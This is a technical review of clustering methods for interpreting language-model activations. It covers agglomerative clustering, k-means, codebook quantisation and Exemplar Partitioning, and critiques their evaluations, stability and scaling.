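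Some clusters followed stereotypes in BERT's training text. One grouped "Moms" and "Granny" with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". It also included "housekeeping" from a sentence that praised welfare staff for good housekeeping and didn't mention women. The name "Musa", in a list of footballers, fell into a cluster of Arab names although the sentence didn't mention anyone's origin. Dalvi and colleagues warn that a system for approving loans should not rely on such information. The clusters show that this information is present in BERT's activations, but not that any prediction depends on it.

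### How the clusters compare with linguistic categories

Dalvi and colleagues compared all 1,000 clusters with existing sets of categories. They counted a match when at least 90 percent of a cluster's words belonged to one category. Only 30 percent of the last layer's clusters matched a part of speech, and 23 percent matched a pattern of capital letters. Every other set, including sentence structure and dictionary meanings, matched fewer than 10 percent.

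The 30 percent depends on how fine the categories are. The standard list separates singular from plural nouns and distinguishes several kinds of verb. A cluster of food words that is 70 percent singular and 30 percent plural matches neither kind of noun, but it matches "noun". When Dalvi and colleagues merged the list into nine broad parts of speech, the share of matching clusters rose to 50 percent. A match can also hide a distinction, since the percentages and the amounts of money both count as "number". The part-of-speech labels came from a classifier built on BERT itself, so some of the agreement may come from features that the classifier and the clusters share.

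Clusters of words with the same letter sequences were most common in the embedding layer, which comes before the 12 layers and doesn't use the context. They became rarer with every layer after that. Clusters that matched parts of speech or sentence structure were most common in the middle and upper layers. Clusters of words with related dictionary meanings, such as words for family members, became rarer after the middle layers. Two other language models, RoBERTa and XLNet, showed broadly the same pattern, except that matches with grammatical categories dropped in XLNet's last layers.

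Liétard, Denis and Keller (2024), in *To Word Senses and Beyond*, tested word meanings more directly, with a larger version of BERT. They used 52,997 occurrences of 1,560 nouns, which people had linked to 3,855 concepts in WordNet, a database that groups synonyms. Their method first clusters the occurrences of each noun separately, which can put a trial in court and a trial of skill in different clusters. It then averages the activations in each cluster and clusters the averages from all the nouns together, which can group the skill sense of "trial" with "test". This scored above 0.60 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with WordNet, and did better than clustering all the occurrences in a single step. They used the labels of 10 percent of the concepts to choose the settings, so the method isn't entirely unsupervised.

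### Cheaper algorithms

Agglomerative clustering with Ward's criterion needs the distance between every pair of points. For 200,000 activations that is about 20 billion pairs, which Dalvi and colleagues say takes about 400 GB of memory. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of points, so a million activations would need about 10,000 GB. This is why they used only 210,000 of their 5 million words.

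K-means only has to store the points and the centroids, but it was not an obvious replacement because it always assigns points to the nearest centroid, so it can't produce irregularly shaped clusters. The clusters Dalvi and colleagues found did have irregular shapes. When they tried to add new words by finding the nearest centroid, many words ended up in the wrong cluster, and they had to train a classifier instead.

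Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, compared the two algorithms and a third, the Leaders algorithm. Leaders goes through the activations once and groups each one with an earlier activation if the two are close enough. It then averages each group and runs agglomerative clustering on the averages. Its distance threshold is similar to the one in Exemplar Partitioning.

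They scored each result in two ways. Alignment is the share of clusters in which at least 95 percent of the words belong to one category. Coverage is the share of categories that at least one cluster matches in this way. Suppose the categories are nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and there are four clusters. Two clusters contain only nouns, one contains only verbs, and one is half adjectives and half adverbs. Alignment is 3/4, because three clusters match a category, and coverage is 2/4, because only nouns and verbs have a matching cluster. A method that split the nouns into hundreds of clusters containing only nouns would have high alignment but low coverage.

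These are the results for parts of speech in BERT's last layer, with 600 clusters:

| Algorithm | Word occurrences | Alignment | Coverage | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agglomerative | 245,000 | 47.8% | 60.0% | 450 GB |
| K-means | 245,000 | 60.2% | 60.0% | not reported |
| Leaders | 906,000 | 62.0% | 71.1% | 421 GB |
| K-means | 906,000 | 68.3% | 75.5% | 14 GB |

K-means matched or beat agglomerative clustering even on the same data, and it could use all the data with a small fraction of the memory. It may have clustered better because it keeps reassigning points, while agglomerative clustering never undoes a merger. Leaders did slightly better than k-means only in some comparisons with a detailed set of grammatical categories. The irregular shapes that Dalvi and colleagues saw don't seem to matter much for finding categories of this kind.

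The alignment figures are weak evidence of what BERT learns by itself, because Hawasly and colleagues first trained it further on the same categories they used for scoring, which makes the upper layers separate those categories. The extra training is reasonable for comparing algorithms, because it provides groups that a good algorithm should find. Without it, the figures are much lower. Hawasly and colleagues also ran k-means on Llama-2-7B, and at layer 20 only 27.5 percent of the clusters matched a part of speech, while coverage was 55.6 percent.

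In the same test on Llama, Hawasly and colleagues removed words that occurred fewer than 5 times or more than 1,000 times, which eliminated half the data and reduced coverage to 28.9 percent. Dalvi and colleagues may also have lost coverage by dropping common words. Some parts of speech, such as articles, consist almost entirely of very common words, so this kind of filter probably removes whole categories before clustering starts.

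### Using clusters to explain single predictions

Many tools explain a classifier's prediction by highlighting the words that influenced it most. If the highlighted word is "trump", this doesn't tell the reader whether the network treated it as a verb or as a name. Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, show the cluster that the word's activation belongs to instead. Their method, LACOAT, has four steps:

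1. It clusters the activations of the classifier's training texts with the procedure that Dalvi and colleagues used for BERT, into 400 or 600 clusters depending on the task.
2. For a new text, it finds the influential tokens with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradient of the output while the input changes gradually from a blank one to the actual text. It keeps the top tokens that together account for half of the total influence.
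3. A second classifier, trained on the cluster numbers from step 1, assigns the activation of each of these tokens to a cluster.
4. ChatGPT receives the text and examples from the cluster, and describes what they have in common.

The third step is the least reliable. In the last layer of a BERT that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, it found the right cluster for 68 percent of held-out activations, so nearly a third of the explanations would show examples from the wrong cluster. The right cluster was among its top five guesses 94 percent of the time, so many of the mistakes are probably between similar clusters.

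Four people rated the explanations of 50 predictions. They found the cluster relevant in 48 cases and helpful for understanding the prediction in 44. ChatGPT's descriptions helped in only 17 cases, and the classifier was right in 16 of those. For wrong predictions, ChatGPT mostly replied that the text and the cluster had nothing in common. This reply could serve as a warning that the prediction is wrong, but most of the raters found it a hindrance.

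Yu and colleagues also tested whether predictions depend on the clusters. The classifier bases its decision on the last-layer activation of a special token that stands for the whole text. They subtracted the centroid of the most relevant cluster from this activation and counted how often the prediction changed. For comparison, they subtracted random vectors of the same length. They used RoBERTa and three tasks, the last of which asks whether one sentence follows from another:

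| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after subtracting the centroid | Predictions changed | Changed by random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 96.3% | 55.9% | 44.0% | 0.1% |
| Toxic comments | 91.6% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 0.1% |
| Sentence pairs | 87.7% | 82.1% | 8.8% | 0.6% |

The contrast with random vectors is large, but random vectors are an easy comparison. RoBERTa's activations have 768 entries, so a random vector of length *L* moves an activation by only about *L*/√768, or *L*/28, along any particular direction. Subtracting one therefore hardly moves the activation along the direction that separates positive from negative reviews. The centroid of a cluster of positive reviews points largely along that direction. In RoBERTa's last layer, 95 percent of the clusters consisted almost entirely of reviews with the same label, so subtracting almost any of their centroids might have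 changed the prediction. The test supports the claim that these clusters contain the information the classifier uses. To test whether a prediction depends on a particular cluster, such as praise for the actors, one would have to compare the effect of subtracting its centroid with that of subtracting the centroids of other clusters of positive reviews.

### Splitting 64 clusters into 2,048

A study from September 2026 applied k-means to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba. Its author collected nearly 25 million activations from layer 20, one per token, from 50,000 documents in the Pile, a large public collection of text and code. The author took a random million of them, subtracted the mean activation and scaled each result to length 1, so that only its direction mattered. K-means sorted these into 64 clusters, then split every cluster in two over five rounds, giving 64 × 2⁵ = 2,048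 clusters. The author then assigned each of the nearly 25 million activations to the nearest cluster.

The first 64 clusters already included nouns, adjectives, place names and drug codes. The noun cluster split into physical things and social or abstract ones, and then into objects, spaces, concepts and groups. Other splits made less sense. For example, "is", "was", "are" and "be" appeared on both sides when the verb cluster split. Three of the 2,048 clusters contained the word "in", one after a verb, one in medical text and one at the start of a sentence, so the clusters partly reflect a word's context, not only the word itself.

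The author used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge how coherent the clusters were. In each trial, Gemini was given two sets of 20 short passages. One set came from a single cluster, and the other contained one passage from each of 20 other clusters. Gemini had to pick the set that came from a single cluster, so guessing would be right half the time. Over 500 trials, it was right about 97 percent of the time for the k-means clusters, compared with about 79 percent for the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the same layer.

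Dalvi and colleagues' annotation lacked this kind of comparison, which gives good evidence that the central passages of each cluster have something in common. It is weaker evidence of how specific the clusters are, because the judge could recognise a set of 20 nouns among mixed words even if the nouns shared no narrower theme, and accuracy was already close to its maximum with 64 clusters.

The comparison with the SAE is much weaker, as the author points out. The judge saw the 20 passages closest to each cluster's centroid and the 20 on which each SAE feature was most active. With 64 clusters, each cluster had about 161,000 passages on average, so the judge saw only the closest 0.01 percent. The SAE had 65,536 features with only about 39 passages each, so the judge saw about half of each feature's passages, including many on which the feature was barely active. Earlier work had found such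 weak examples hard to interpret. Even with 2,048 clusters, the judge saw only the closest 0.4 percent, so the imbalance remained. Keeping only the segments near each centroid also made ACE's image concepts look more coherent. A fairer test would take the same top percentage of passages from each cluster and feature, or choose passages at random.

The author also changed the model's activations while it was running, a form of steering. At the last token of a prompt, the author replaced the activation $a$ with

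$$a' = m + \lVert a-m \rVert\,\frac{c}{\lVert c \rVert}$$

where $m$ is the mean activation and $c$ is the centroid of a chosen cluster. This keeps the activation's distance from the mean but replaces its direction. If $a-m$ is (3, 4) and the centroid points along (1, 0), the new difference is (5, 0), and nothing else about the original token remains.

The study gives two examples of inserting a cluster's centroid. In the first, the prompt ended partway through a line of Java code that imports a package whose name begins with "java". After the centroid of a cluster of package names beginning with "org" was inserted, the model continued with a package of that kind. In the second, the prompt ended mid-sentence after "was". With the centroid for full stops inserted, the model continued with a capital letter, as if starting a new sentence. We would expect both results if the model uses the centroid's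 direction. But two examples are too few to estimate a success rate, and the study doesn't report what other centroids or random directions would do. Both clusters also consist mainly of one token, so inserting the centroid is close to swapping that token into the prompt. Neither example tests a cluster of different words with a shared meaning, such as the place names.

Dalvi and colleagues clustered BERT's activations in 2022, and Hawasly and colleagues ran k-means on a 7-billion-parameter model in 2024. The author is therefore wrong to say that no earlier research had looked for a language model's features by clustering, and mentions only Exemplar Partitioning as a close relative. *How are activations in a transformer clustered together*, an earlier blog post, had argued that the nearest neighbours of any activation reveal what it stands for.

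In a weekend experiment described in *stefanhex's shortform*, k-means explained 72 to 87 percent of the variance in a language model's activations. Explained variance is the share of the total squared distance from the mean that disappears when each point is replaced by its centroid. Grouping the points 0, 1, 9 and 10 into two clusters, for example, explains 81/82, or about 99 percent, of their variance. Simple SAEs did about as well as k-means and better ones outperformed it, but stefanhex didn't count the result as evidence for or against SAEs.

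### Clustering tokens by susceptibility

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) clusters tokens by how the network's predictions respond to small changes in its weights, rather than by activations. The experiments used Pythia-14M, a language model with only 14 million parameters, and 780,000 tokens from 13 parts of the Pile.

The response is called susceptibility. Gordon and colleagues compute it separately for each of 32 components of the model, such as an attention head, which passes information between tokens. A sampling procedure draws many slightly altered versions of the weights, favouring those that stay close to the trained weights and keep the loss low. The susceptibility of component *C* for a token *y* after a context *x* is

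$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C,\ \ell_{xy} - L\big]$$

Here $\phi_C$ is the change in the model's average loss when only the weights of component *C* move, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on this one token, and $L$ is the average loss. Suppose three draws give $\phi_C$ the values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and $\ell_{xy}-L$ the values 0, 0.3 and 0.6. The two rise together, with a covariance of 0.02, so the susceptibility is −0.02. A negative value means that if a change to the component makes the model worse overall, it harms this prediction more than most. Each token gets 32 such values, one per component.

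Gordon and colleagues also prove that each list is a weighted sum of the model's responses to patterns in the training text, with weights that depend only on the text. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore have similar lists, even if the tokens differ.

They link each token to its 45 nearest neighbours and look for groups with low conductance, which is the share of a group's links, by weight, that lead outside it. If a group's links have a total weight of 1,000 and 100 of that is on links leading outside, the conductance is 0.1. A random group has a conductance of about 1. The algorithm starts from a random token, finds the group around it with the lowest conductance, removes that group and starts again. It rejects groups that have fewer than 20 tokens or contain nearly every token the search reached, so, like density-based methods, it doesn't force every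 token into a cluster.

Clustering produced 510 clusters. It separated asterisks used for multiplication from asterisks used to format text, and opening quotation marks from closing ones. Other clusters grouped different tokens with the same role, such as the letters *h*, *u* and *y* as variables after a multiplication sign, or "will", "must" and "should" after a subject. A language model labeled the clusters, and the researchers reviewed the labels. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, a single theme fitted more than 90 percent of the tokens.

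Gordon and colleagues tested whether the clusters could come from adding noise to the weights, whatever the model has learned. When they replaced their sampling procedure with random noise that ignores the loss, they found only 288 clusters, with less variety of tokens in each. The clusters also no longer separated opening from closing quotation marks.

In five larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, Gordon and colleagues found between 241 and 358 clusters, fewer than in the smallest model. The 510 original groups still had low conductance in these models, so the larger models also process the members of each group alike. Gordon and colleagues suggest that the sampling may work less well in larger models. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give a reason to suspect this. They used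 the same kind of sampler on Pythia-1B to estimate a different quantity. With standard settings, it moved each weight by several times the weight's own size, which changed the model's predictions. When they made the settings strict enough to prevent this, the draws reflected little except the random spread they had specified. The changes to the weights may therefore not be small in large models, so the responses may describe a network that behaves differently from the trained one.

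Gordon and colleagues compared their 510 clusters with SAE features and found a match for 259 of them, or 50.8 percent. No SAEs were available for Pythia-14M, so they used three SAEs for Pythia-70M, each with 32,768 features. They took up to 30 passages from each cluster. A feature matched a cluster if, in at least 80 percent of these passages, its activation on the cluster's token was at least 0.1 and in the top tenth for that passage. In randomly chosen other clusters, the matched features nearly always met these two activation thresholds in fewer than 5 percent of the passages. For example, the best feature for a cluster of opening brackets after function names met them in 93 percent of that cluster's passages and 4 percent of the others.

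Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the match rate. Several SAE features are usually active on a token, but their method puts each token in only one cluster, so a cluster may correspond to a combination of features and match none of them. The matching rule can also be too lenient. A feature that is active on every opening bracket would match the cluster of brackets after function names, because few of the randomly chosen clusters contain brackets. Many of the 510 clusters contain a single repeated token, and a feature that detects only that token would match the cluster. The 50.8 percent match rate shows that the two methods often pick out the same tokens, but it doesn't measure how often they agree on the context that sets a cluster apart.

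## Do collapse and drift return when a language model's activations are clustered?

Researchers kept BERT and Llama-2 frozen while clustering their activations, so the points couldn't move and the trivial solution was impossible. Several newer methods for language models loosen this condition. Some train a small encoder that changes the activations before clustering them. Another processes activations as a stream and could move each cluster's centre as new members arrive. The language model stays frozen in these methods, but milder forms of collapse and drift can return through changes to the encoder or the cluster centres.

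### Codebook collapse

Vector quantisation replaces each activation with the nearest entry in a codebook, a learned list of vectors. Each entry is a code, and the activations nearest to it form its cluster. The usual way to learn a codebook is a VQ-VAE, which trains three parts together. An encoder turns an input $x$ into an activation $z_e$, the codebook supplies the nearest code $z_q$, and a decoder $D$ rebuilds the input from the code:

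$$L = \lVert x - D(z_q)\rVert^2 + \lVert \mathrm{sg}[z_e] - z_q\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert z_e - \mathrm{sg}[z_q]\rVert^2$$

sg marks a quantity that training treats as fixed, so the second term moves the code towards the activation, and the third, the commitment loss, moves the activation towards the code. Both terms are k-means errors, and the commitment loss exerts the same pull that lets deep clustering collapse. The reconstruction term counteracts this pull, as in DCN.

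In codebook collapse, most codes receive no activations. *Beyond Stationarity* (Lu, Koyun and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the encoder. Every training step changes the encoder's output for all inputs, but only the codes that receive activations in that step move. In the earlier example of stale centroids, an encoder update left all four activations, now at 6, 7, 15 and 16, nearest to the centroid at 9.5. If the centroids are codes, that code moves to the activations' mean, 11, and keeps all four, while the code at 0.5 receives nothing and never moves again. The error has risen from 1.0 before the encoder update to 82. Moving each centroid to the mean of its old members would have repaired this, but each code moves only toward its current members.

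If the encoder is frozen, a codebook of k-means centroids doesn't move, because each code is already the mean of its points. The paper also predicts that larger batches reduce the problem, and that a batch containing the whole dataset would leave no dead codes. That prediction holds only if the encoder changes in small steps. In the example, a code died even though the batch contained all four points.

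*NSVQ*, a later paper from the same group by Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), describes how this damage can lead to more damage. Choosing the nearest code has no gradient, so training computes the decoder's gradient at the code and passes it to the encoder as if it had been computed at the activation. Suppose the decoder's loss at position $z$ is $(z-3)^2$. An activation at 2 should move up, towards 3. But if its nearest code is at 5, the gradient there is +4, and training moves the activation down. Dead codes leave the remaining activations further from their codes, so the encoder gets worse gradients and may drift further.

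To test this, Lu and colleagues multiplied the encoder's learning rate by factors from 0.1 to 10. At higher rates, the encoder drifted faster, activations switched codes more often, and most codes fell out of use. They then repeated the test while pulling nearby unchosen codes towards each activation and replacing codes that stayed unused. Drift and switching still increased, but nearly all the codes stayed in use. Codes therefore seem to fall out of use because they fall behind the encoder. Even when training resumed from a good codebook, the k-means centroids of a fully trained autoencoder, code use declined.

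With 65,536 codes and ImageNet photographs, ordinary training ended up using only 1.4 percent of the codes. The full method used all of them, and its rebuilt images had an FID of 2.10. A rival method also used every code but had a worse FID of 2.39, so full use doesn't guarantee a good codebook. The full method also freezes the encoder once the commitment loss stops falling, but the protections alone brought use to 100 percent and the FID to 2.24.

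### CLVQ-VAE

These encoders learned from scratch. A language model's activations are already well structured, so an encoder placed on top of them may need to change very little. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced CLVQ-VAE, which shows the effects of a larger change.

The method takes a word's activation from a lower layer of a frozen model, replaces it with one of 400 codes, and trains a decoder to predict the word's activation at a higher layer. For BERT and RoBERTa these are layers 8 and 12. Neighbouring layers repeat much of the same information, and the codes are meant to keep what matters for the later layer. The encoder mixes the original activation with a trainable transformation of it:

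$$z_e = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\mathrm{LN}(Wx+b)$$

LN rescales the list to a standard mean and spread. Training adjusts $\alpha$, which can't exceed 0.5, so at least half of the mixture is always the original activation.

The moving-average method keeps a running count $N$ of each code's activations and a running sum $m$, and sets the code to $m/N$. With every batch, it multiplies both totals by 0.99 and adds 0.01 times the new count and the new sum. A code with $N$ = 10 and $m$ = 5 is at 0.5. If two activations arrive at 1.5, the totals become 9.92 and 4.98, and the code moves to 0.502. If none arrive, both totals shrink by the same factor and the code stays at 0.5. Moving averages therefore steady the codes in use but can't revive a dead one. In the ImageNet test above, they raised code use only from 1.4 to 4.5 percent.

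During training, the method also samples each activation's code from the five nearest instead of always taking the nearest. The probability of drawing a code is proportional to $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is its squared distance from the activation. With only three codes, at squared distances of 1, 2 and 3, the probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A code that is often second nearest therefore still receives some activations.

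Garg and colleagues measured how many codes were effectively in use with perplexity, the exponential of the entropy of the code frequencies. It is 400 if all 400 codes are equally common and 1 if a single code receives everything. These are the results for RoBERTa on film reviews:

| Weight of the trainable part, α | Effective codes at the start | After 10 epochs | At the end | Lowest validation loss |
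|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 238 | 237 | 237 | 0.045 |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 181 | 232 | 231 | 0.040 |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 2.0 | 127 | 157 | 0.036 |
| Fixed at 0.75 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 40 | 0.033 |
| Fixed at 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 147 | 0.032 |
| Learned, up to 0.5 | 2.0 | 199 | 211 | 0.033 |
| Learned, up to 1 | 1.9 | 26 | 63 | 0.033 |

When α is 0, the encoder doesn't change the activations, and many codes stay in use. When the trainable part is strong, nearly all words start out in one or two codes, even though the language model's activations are the same in every row. This is probably because the codes start at the k-means centroids of the original activations, and the untrained transformation moves the activations away from them. Most runs partly recover. But an encoder with more freedom predicts the higher layer better, which lowers the loss. The cap of 0.5 is a compromise that gave nearly the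 lowest loss while keeping 211 effective codes.

A heavier commitment loss also causes collapse. Raising its weight from 0.1 to 1 cut the effective codes from 210 to 24 on the film reviews and from 164 to 31 on toxic comments. Sampling made little difference, giving 211 effective codes when sampling from five, compared with 207 when always taking the nearest code. The k-means start and the limited encoder probably do most to keep the codes in use.

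### What people saw in CLVQ-VAE's clusters

Fourteen people looked at word clouds for 19 sentences from film reviews. Each cloud showed the words assigned to the same code as the sentence's most influential word. The participants guessed, without seeing the sentence, whether the model had classified it as positive or negative. They were right 78 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for clouds from LACOAT's agglomerative clusters and about 50 percent expected from guessing. Agreement between annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.86, compared with 0.59 for LACOAT. About half of the model's predictions were wrong, so participants could score well only if the clouds reflected the model's prediction rather than the sentence's actual sentiment.

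Garg, Yu and Sajjad describe one of those mistakes in *Facilitating Audits of Language Models*. A review praised an actor's impersonations, but the model relied on a cluster of imitation words such as "parody" and "fake" and classified the review as negative.

The 24-point gap amounts to four or five of the 19 sentences, so a different sample could change it noticeably. The task also favours clusters that separate words by verdict, as CLVQ-VAE's often do. In RoBERTa, CLVQ-VAE assigned "entertainment" in a negative review to a code whose words came from negative reviews 91 percent of the time, and "entertainment" in a positive review to a different code, whose words were 97 percent from positive reviews. A cluster about camera work might be just as real without helping the annotators with this task.

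Four language models also rated how well the clusters explained predictions, on a scale from 1 to 3. CLVQ-VAE averaged 1.89, slightly above agglomerative clustering's 1.68. *Facilitating Audits of Language Models* reports that the judges chose CLVQ-VAE "about two-thirds of the time", but that figure is the share of comparisons between methods in which CLVQ-VAE had the higher average rating.

A further test removed the direction of a sentence's code from the activation that represents the sentence, then measured how accurately a separately trained classifier could still classify the sentiment. For RoBERTa on film reviews, accuracy fell from 88 to 6 percent. Removing a random direction left it at 82 percent, and removing the direction of another code in use left it at 62 percent. The code is therefore specific to the sentence. But guessing between two classes would give 50 percent, so the removal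 mostly reversed the classifier's answers and didn't erase the sentiment. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, CLVQ-VAE had the strongest effect in five and agglomerative clustering in three.

### Vector Quantized Latent Concepts

Agglomerative clustering runs out of memory at a few hundred thousand activations. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) use a codebook mainly to avoid this limit. Their method, VQLC, trains a small encoder, a decoder and 400 codes on activations from only the last layer of a frozen model.

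VQLC has several safeguards against the failures above. It picks the starting codes one at a time, each time taking the encoder output furthest from the codes already chosen, so that the codes cover sparse regions too. It moves any code that has gone unused for 100 training steps to one of the activations that the codebook represents worst. After training, it freezes the encoder, reassigns all the activations and represents each cluster by the mean of its members. This removes the lag in codes updated by moving averages, which still reflect the encoder's earlier outputs. On a Qwen model, 398 or 399 of the 400 codes ended up with members. Reviving unused codes made only a moderate difference in a test with RoBERTa on news stories, where removing a cluster's direction changed 87.9 percent of predictions with revival and 83.4 percent without it.

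The gain in scale is clearest in memory:

| Method | Activations | Peak memory | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agglomerative (LACOAT) | 200,000 | 229 GB | over 3.5 hours |
| K-means | 500,000 | 17.5 GB | about 7 minutes |
| VQLC | 500,000 | 2.5 GB | about 9 minutes |

LACOAT needed about 3.5 hours for 100,000 activations and failed beyond 200,000. VQLC's memory use barely grows with the data, because it processes small batches and stores only the network and the codes. K-means can also run on batches. For example, DCN's rule for moving centroids needs only one point at a time. VQLC's memory saving over k-means therefore comes from batching, which doesn't require a learned encoder.

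VQLC's clusters were about as good as those of the older methods. The researchers removed a cluster's direction from the activation behind a prediction and measured how much the model's confidence changed. Removing VQLC's directions caused the largest change in 5 of 6 tests on Llama and Qwen, but in only 2 of 6 on BERT and RoBERTa. Many of the margins were tiny, such as 0.168 for VQLC and 0.167 for LACOAT on toxic comments with Qwen.

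### Exemplar Partitioning

In *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Jessica Rumbelow takes a different approach, with no encoder to train and no centres that move. The method builds its clusters, which the paper calls regions, in one pass over the activations:

1. It computes a centre from a sample of activations, subtracts this centre from every activation, and scales each result to length 1.
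2. It measures the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, between pairs of activations in the sample. The researcher chooses a low percentile of these distances as the threshold. At the 1st percentile, two activations count as close only if they are closer than 99 percent of the pairs.
3. It reads the activations as a stream. Each one joins the region of the nearest exemplar if that exemplar lies within the threshold. Otherwise it becomes a new exemplar, and its position never changes.
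4. It stops when a whole batch, usually of 16,384 activations, produces no new exemplar.

Centring matters because a language model's activations share a large common part, which would otherwise make almost every pair look close. For example, the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although they differ in the only entry that varies. Subtracting the centre, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1.

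The researcher doesn't set the number of regions directly, but the percentile largely determines it. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, the 10th percentile gave 203 regions, the 2nd gave 5,129 and the 1st gave 20,295. The number also depends on the text. At layer 20, with the same settings, chat produced 89 regions, mathematics problems 54 and code 42. Building one set of regions took 3.6 million tokens, while the SAEs used for comparison had trained on 4 billion.

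Rumbelow reports that using the running mean of a region's members as its centre often produced a few giant regions, which absorbed most of the stream and converged on the average of all activations. This probably happens because a new activation is closer to the mean of a large mixed cluster than to a single unrelated activation. For example, two vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other are 1.41 apart, but the mean of 100 such vectors, all at right angles, is only about 1.005 from the next one. As a large cluster attracts more activations, its mean becomes still more average, so it attracts even more. The language model is frozen throughout, so the moving centre alone can cause this collapse. The paper gives no figures for how often it happened.

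A fixed exemplar can't drift in this way, and it is always an activation the model produced, whereas a mean may be a point the model never produces. The method also saves the mean of each finished region because the mean often describes the members better than the exemplar does. On a benchmark for detecting named concepts, the method's best result used means and beat the other methods that build their features without labels.

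### Stability from one run to the next

The drawback of fixed exemplars is that the regions depend on the order of the data. Suppose the points are 0, 1 and 2.2, and the distance threshold is 1.5. If 1 arrives first, both other points are within 1.5 of it, so all three form one region. If 0 arrives first, 1 joins it, but 2.2 is too far away and starts a second region.

To measure the effect, Rumbelow built five sets of regions from the same activations in different orders, at each of three thresholds. She used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the regions of two sets by the cosine similarity of their means. A region's stability is its average similarity to its partners in the other four sets. This average leaves out regions that have no partner because one set is larger, which probably makes the regions look slightly more stable than they are.

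A region's stability is partly predictable from a single set. The predictor combines the number of members $|C|$ with the coherence $c$, which is the length of the average of the members' unit vectors. Coherence is 1 if all the members point the same way, and smaller the more they spread out:

$$D = \log_{10}\!\left(|C|\,c^2\right)$$

A region with 1,000 members and a coherence of 0.5 has a $D$ of 2.4, while one with 5 members and a coherence of 0.9 has a $D$ of only 0.6, because five examples give a poor estimate of the mean even when they agree closely. The rank correlation between $D$ and stability was about 0.68 at all three thresholds. The fifth of regions with the highest $D$ had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.83 with their partners, and the fifth with the lowest had 0.59 to 0.62. These are angles of roughly 35 and 53 degrees, so even the most stable regions move considerably between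 runs. Large regions of even density are the hardest case, because any boundary inside them is arbitrary.

SAEs have a similar problem because their features depend on their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same activations of Pythia-160M, in the same order. They paired the features with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 percent of features were shared, and only 30 percent for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B. With nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35 percent of the features still appeared in only one. Some of these had clear meanings, so a single SAE misses concepts that another run would find.

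Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement between runs. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and on average a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. Their rule for matching features was more lenient, requiring a similarity of 0.7 only between decoder directions. Their SAEs were also smaller, and smaller SAEs agreed more in Paulo and Belrose's tests. Most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features were active on 0.18 percent of tokens, against 0.44 percent for the stable ones, and often responded to word fragments or punctuation. Deleting unstable features damaged the reconstruction less than deleting a quarter as many stable ones.

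As a group, however, the unstable features occupy much the same part of the activation space in every run, and each run divides it differently. For instance, two SAEs could describe the same plane without sharing a direction, one using (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the other (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Exemplar Partitioning has a comparable ambiguity when boundaries shift inside a large, even region.

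The numbers for the two methods don't show which is more stable, because one is an average similarity and the other is a share above a threshold. Rumbelow argues that Exemplar Partitioning has an advantage because a single build is enough to identify unstable regions. But SAE features also show some signs of instability. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequently active features tended to be shared by all nine SAEs. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, a language model could tell stable from unstable features with 88 percent accuracy from their written descriptions.

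### Following regions across layers, checkpoints and models

A direction at one layer has no obvious counterpart in another model, whose activations may not even have the same length. Regions with fixed exemplars can be matched because each exemplar comes from a known position in a known text. Suppose "violin" in some passage created a region at layer 12. To find the counterpart at layer 20, the researcher runs the same passage and finds the exemplar nearest to the activation of "violin" at that layer. If that exemplar came from "cello" in another passage, the researcher can run the second passage and look up "cello" at layer 12. If its activation falls in the "violin" region, the two regions correspond in both directions. The same procedure works between checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, and between unrelated models. Building both sets of regions from the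 same texts in the same order avoids adding another difference, but a match can still fail because a boundary is arbitrary rather than because the models differ.

Comparing a model before and after further training can also reveal what the training added. Rumbelow tried this on 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B-it, Google's chat model, each trained to give clues about one secret word without ever saying it. For each version, Rumbelow built regions from layer 32 activations on 500 game transcripts, using only the two formatting tokens at the start of each reply, so none of the sampled tokens could contain the word. The original model then processed the same transcripts, and regions that contained activations from the retrained model but none from the original became candidates. To interpret a candidate, Rumbelow ranked every token in the vocabulary by how similar its embedding (the vector that represents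 it at the model's input) is to the region's mean.

At least one candidate had the secret word among its top four tokens in 17 of the 21 versions, and in 12 the word came first. The candidates for "book" and "song" gave related words such as "novels" and "musicians", which brings the number of versions with a useful candidate to 19. No candidate gave anything useful for "rock" or "salt", at this layer or at six others.

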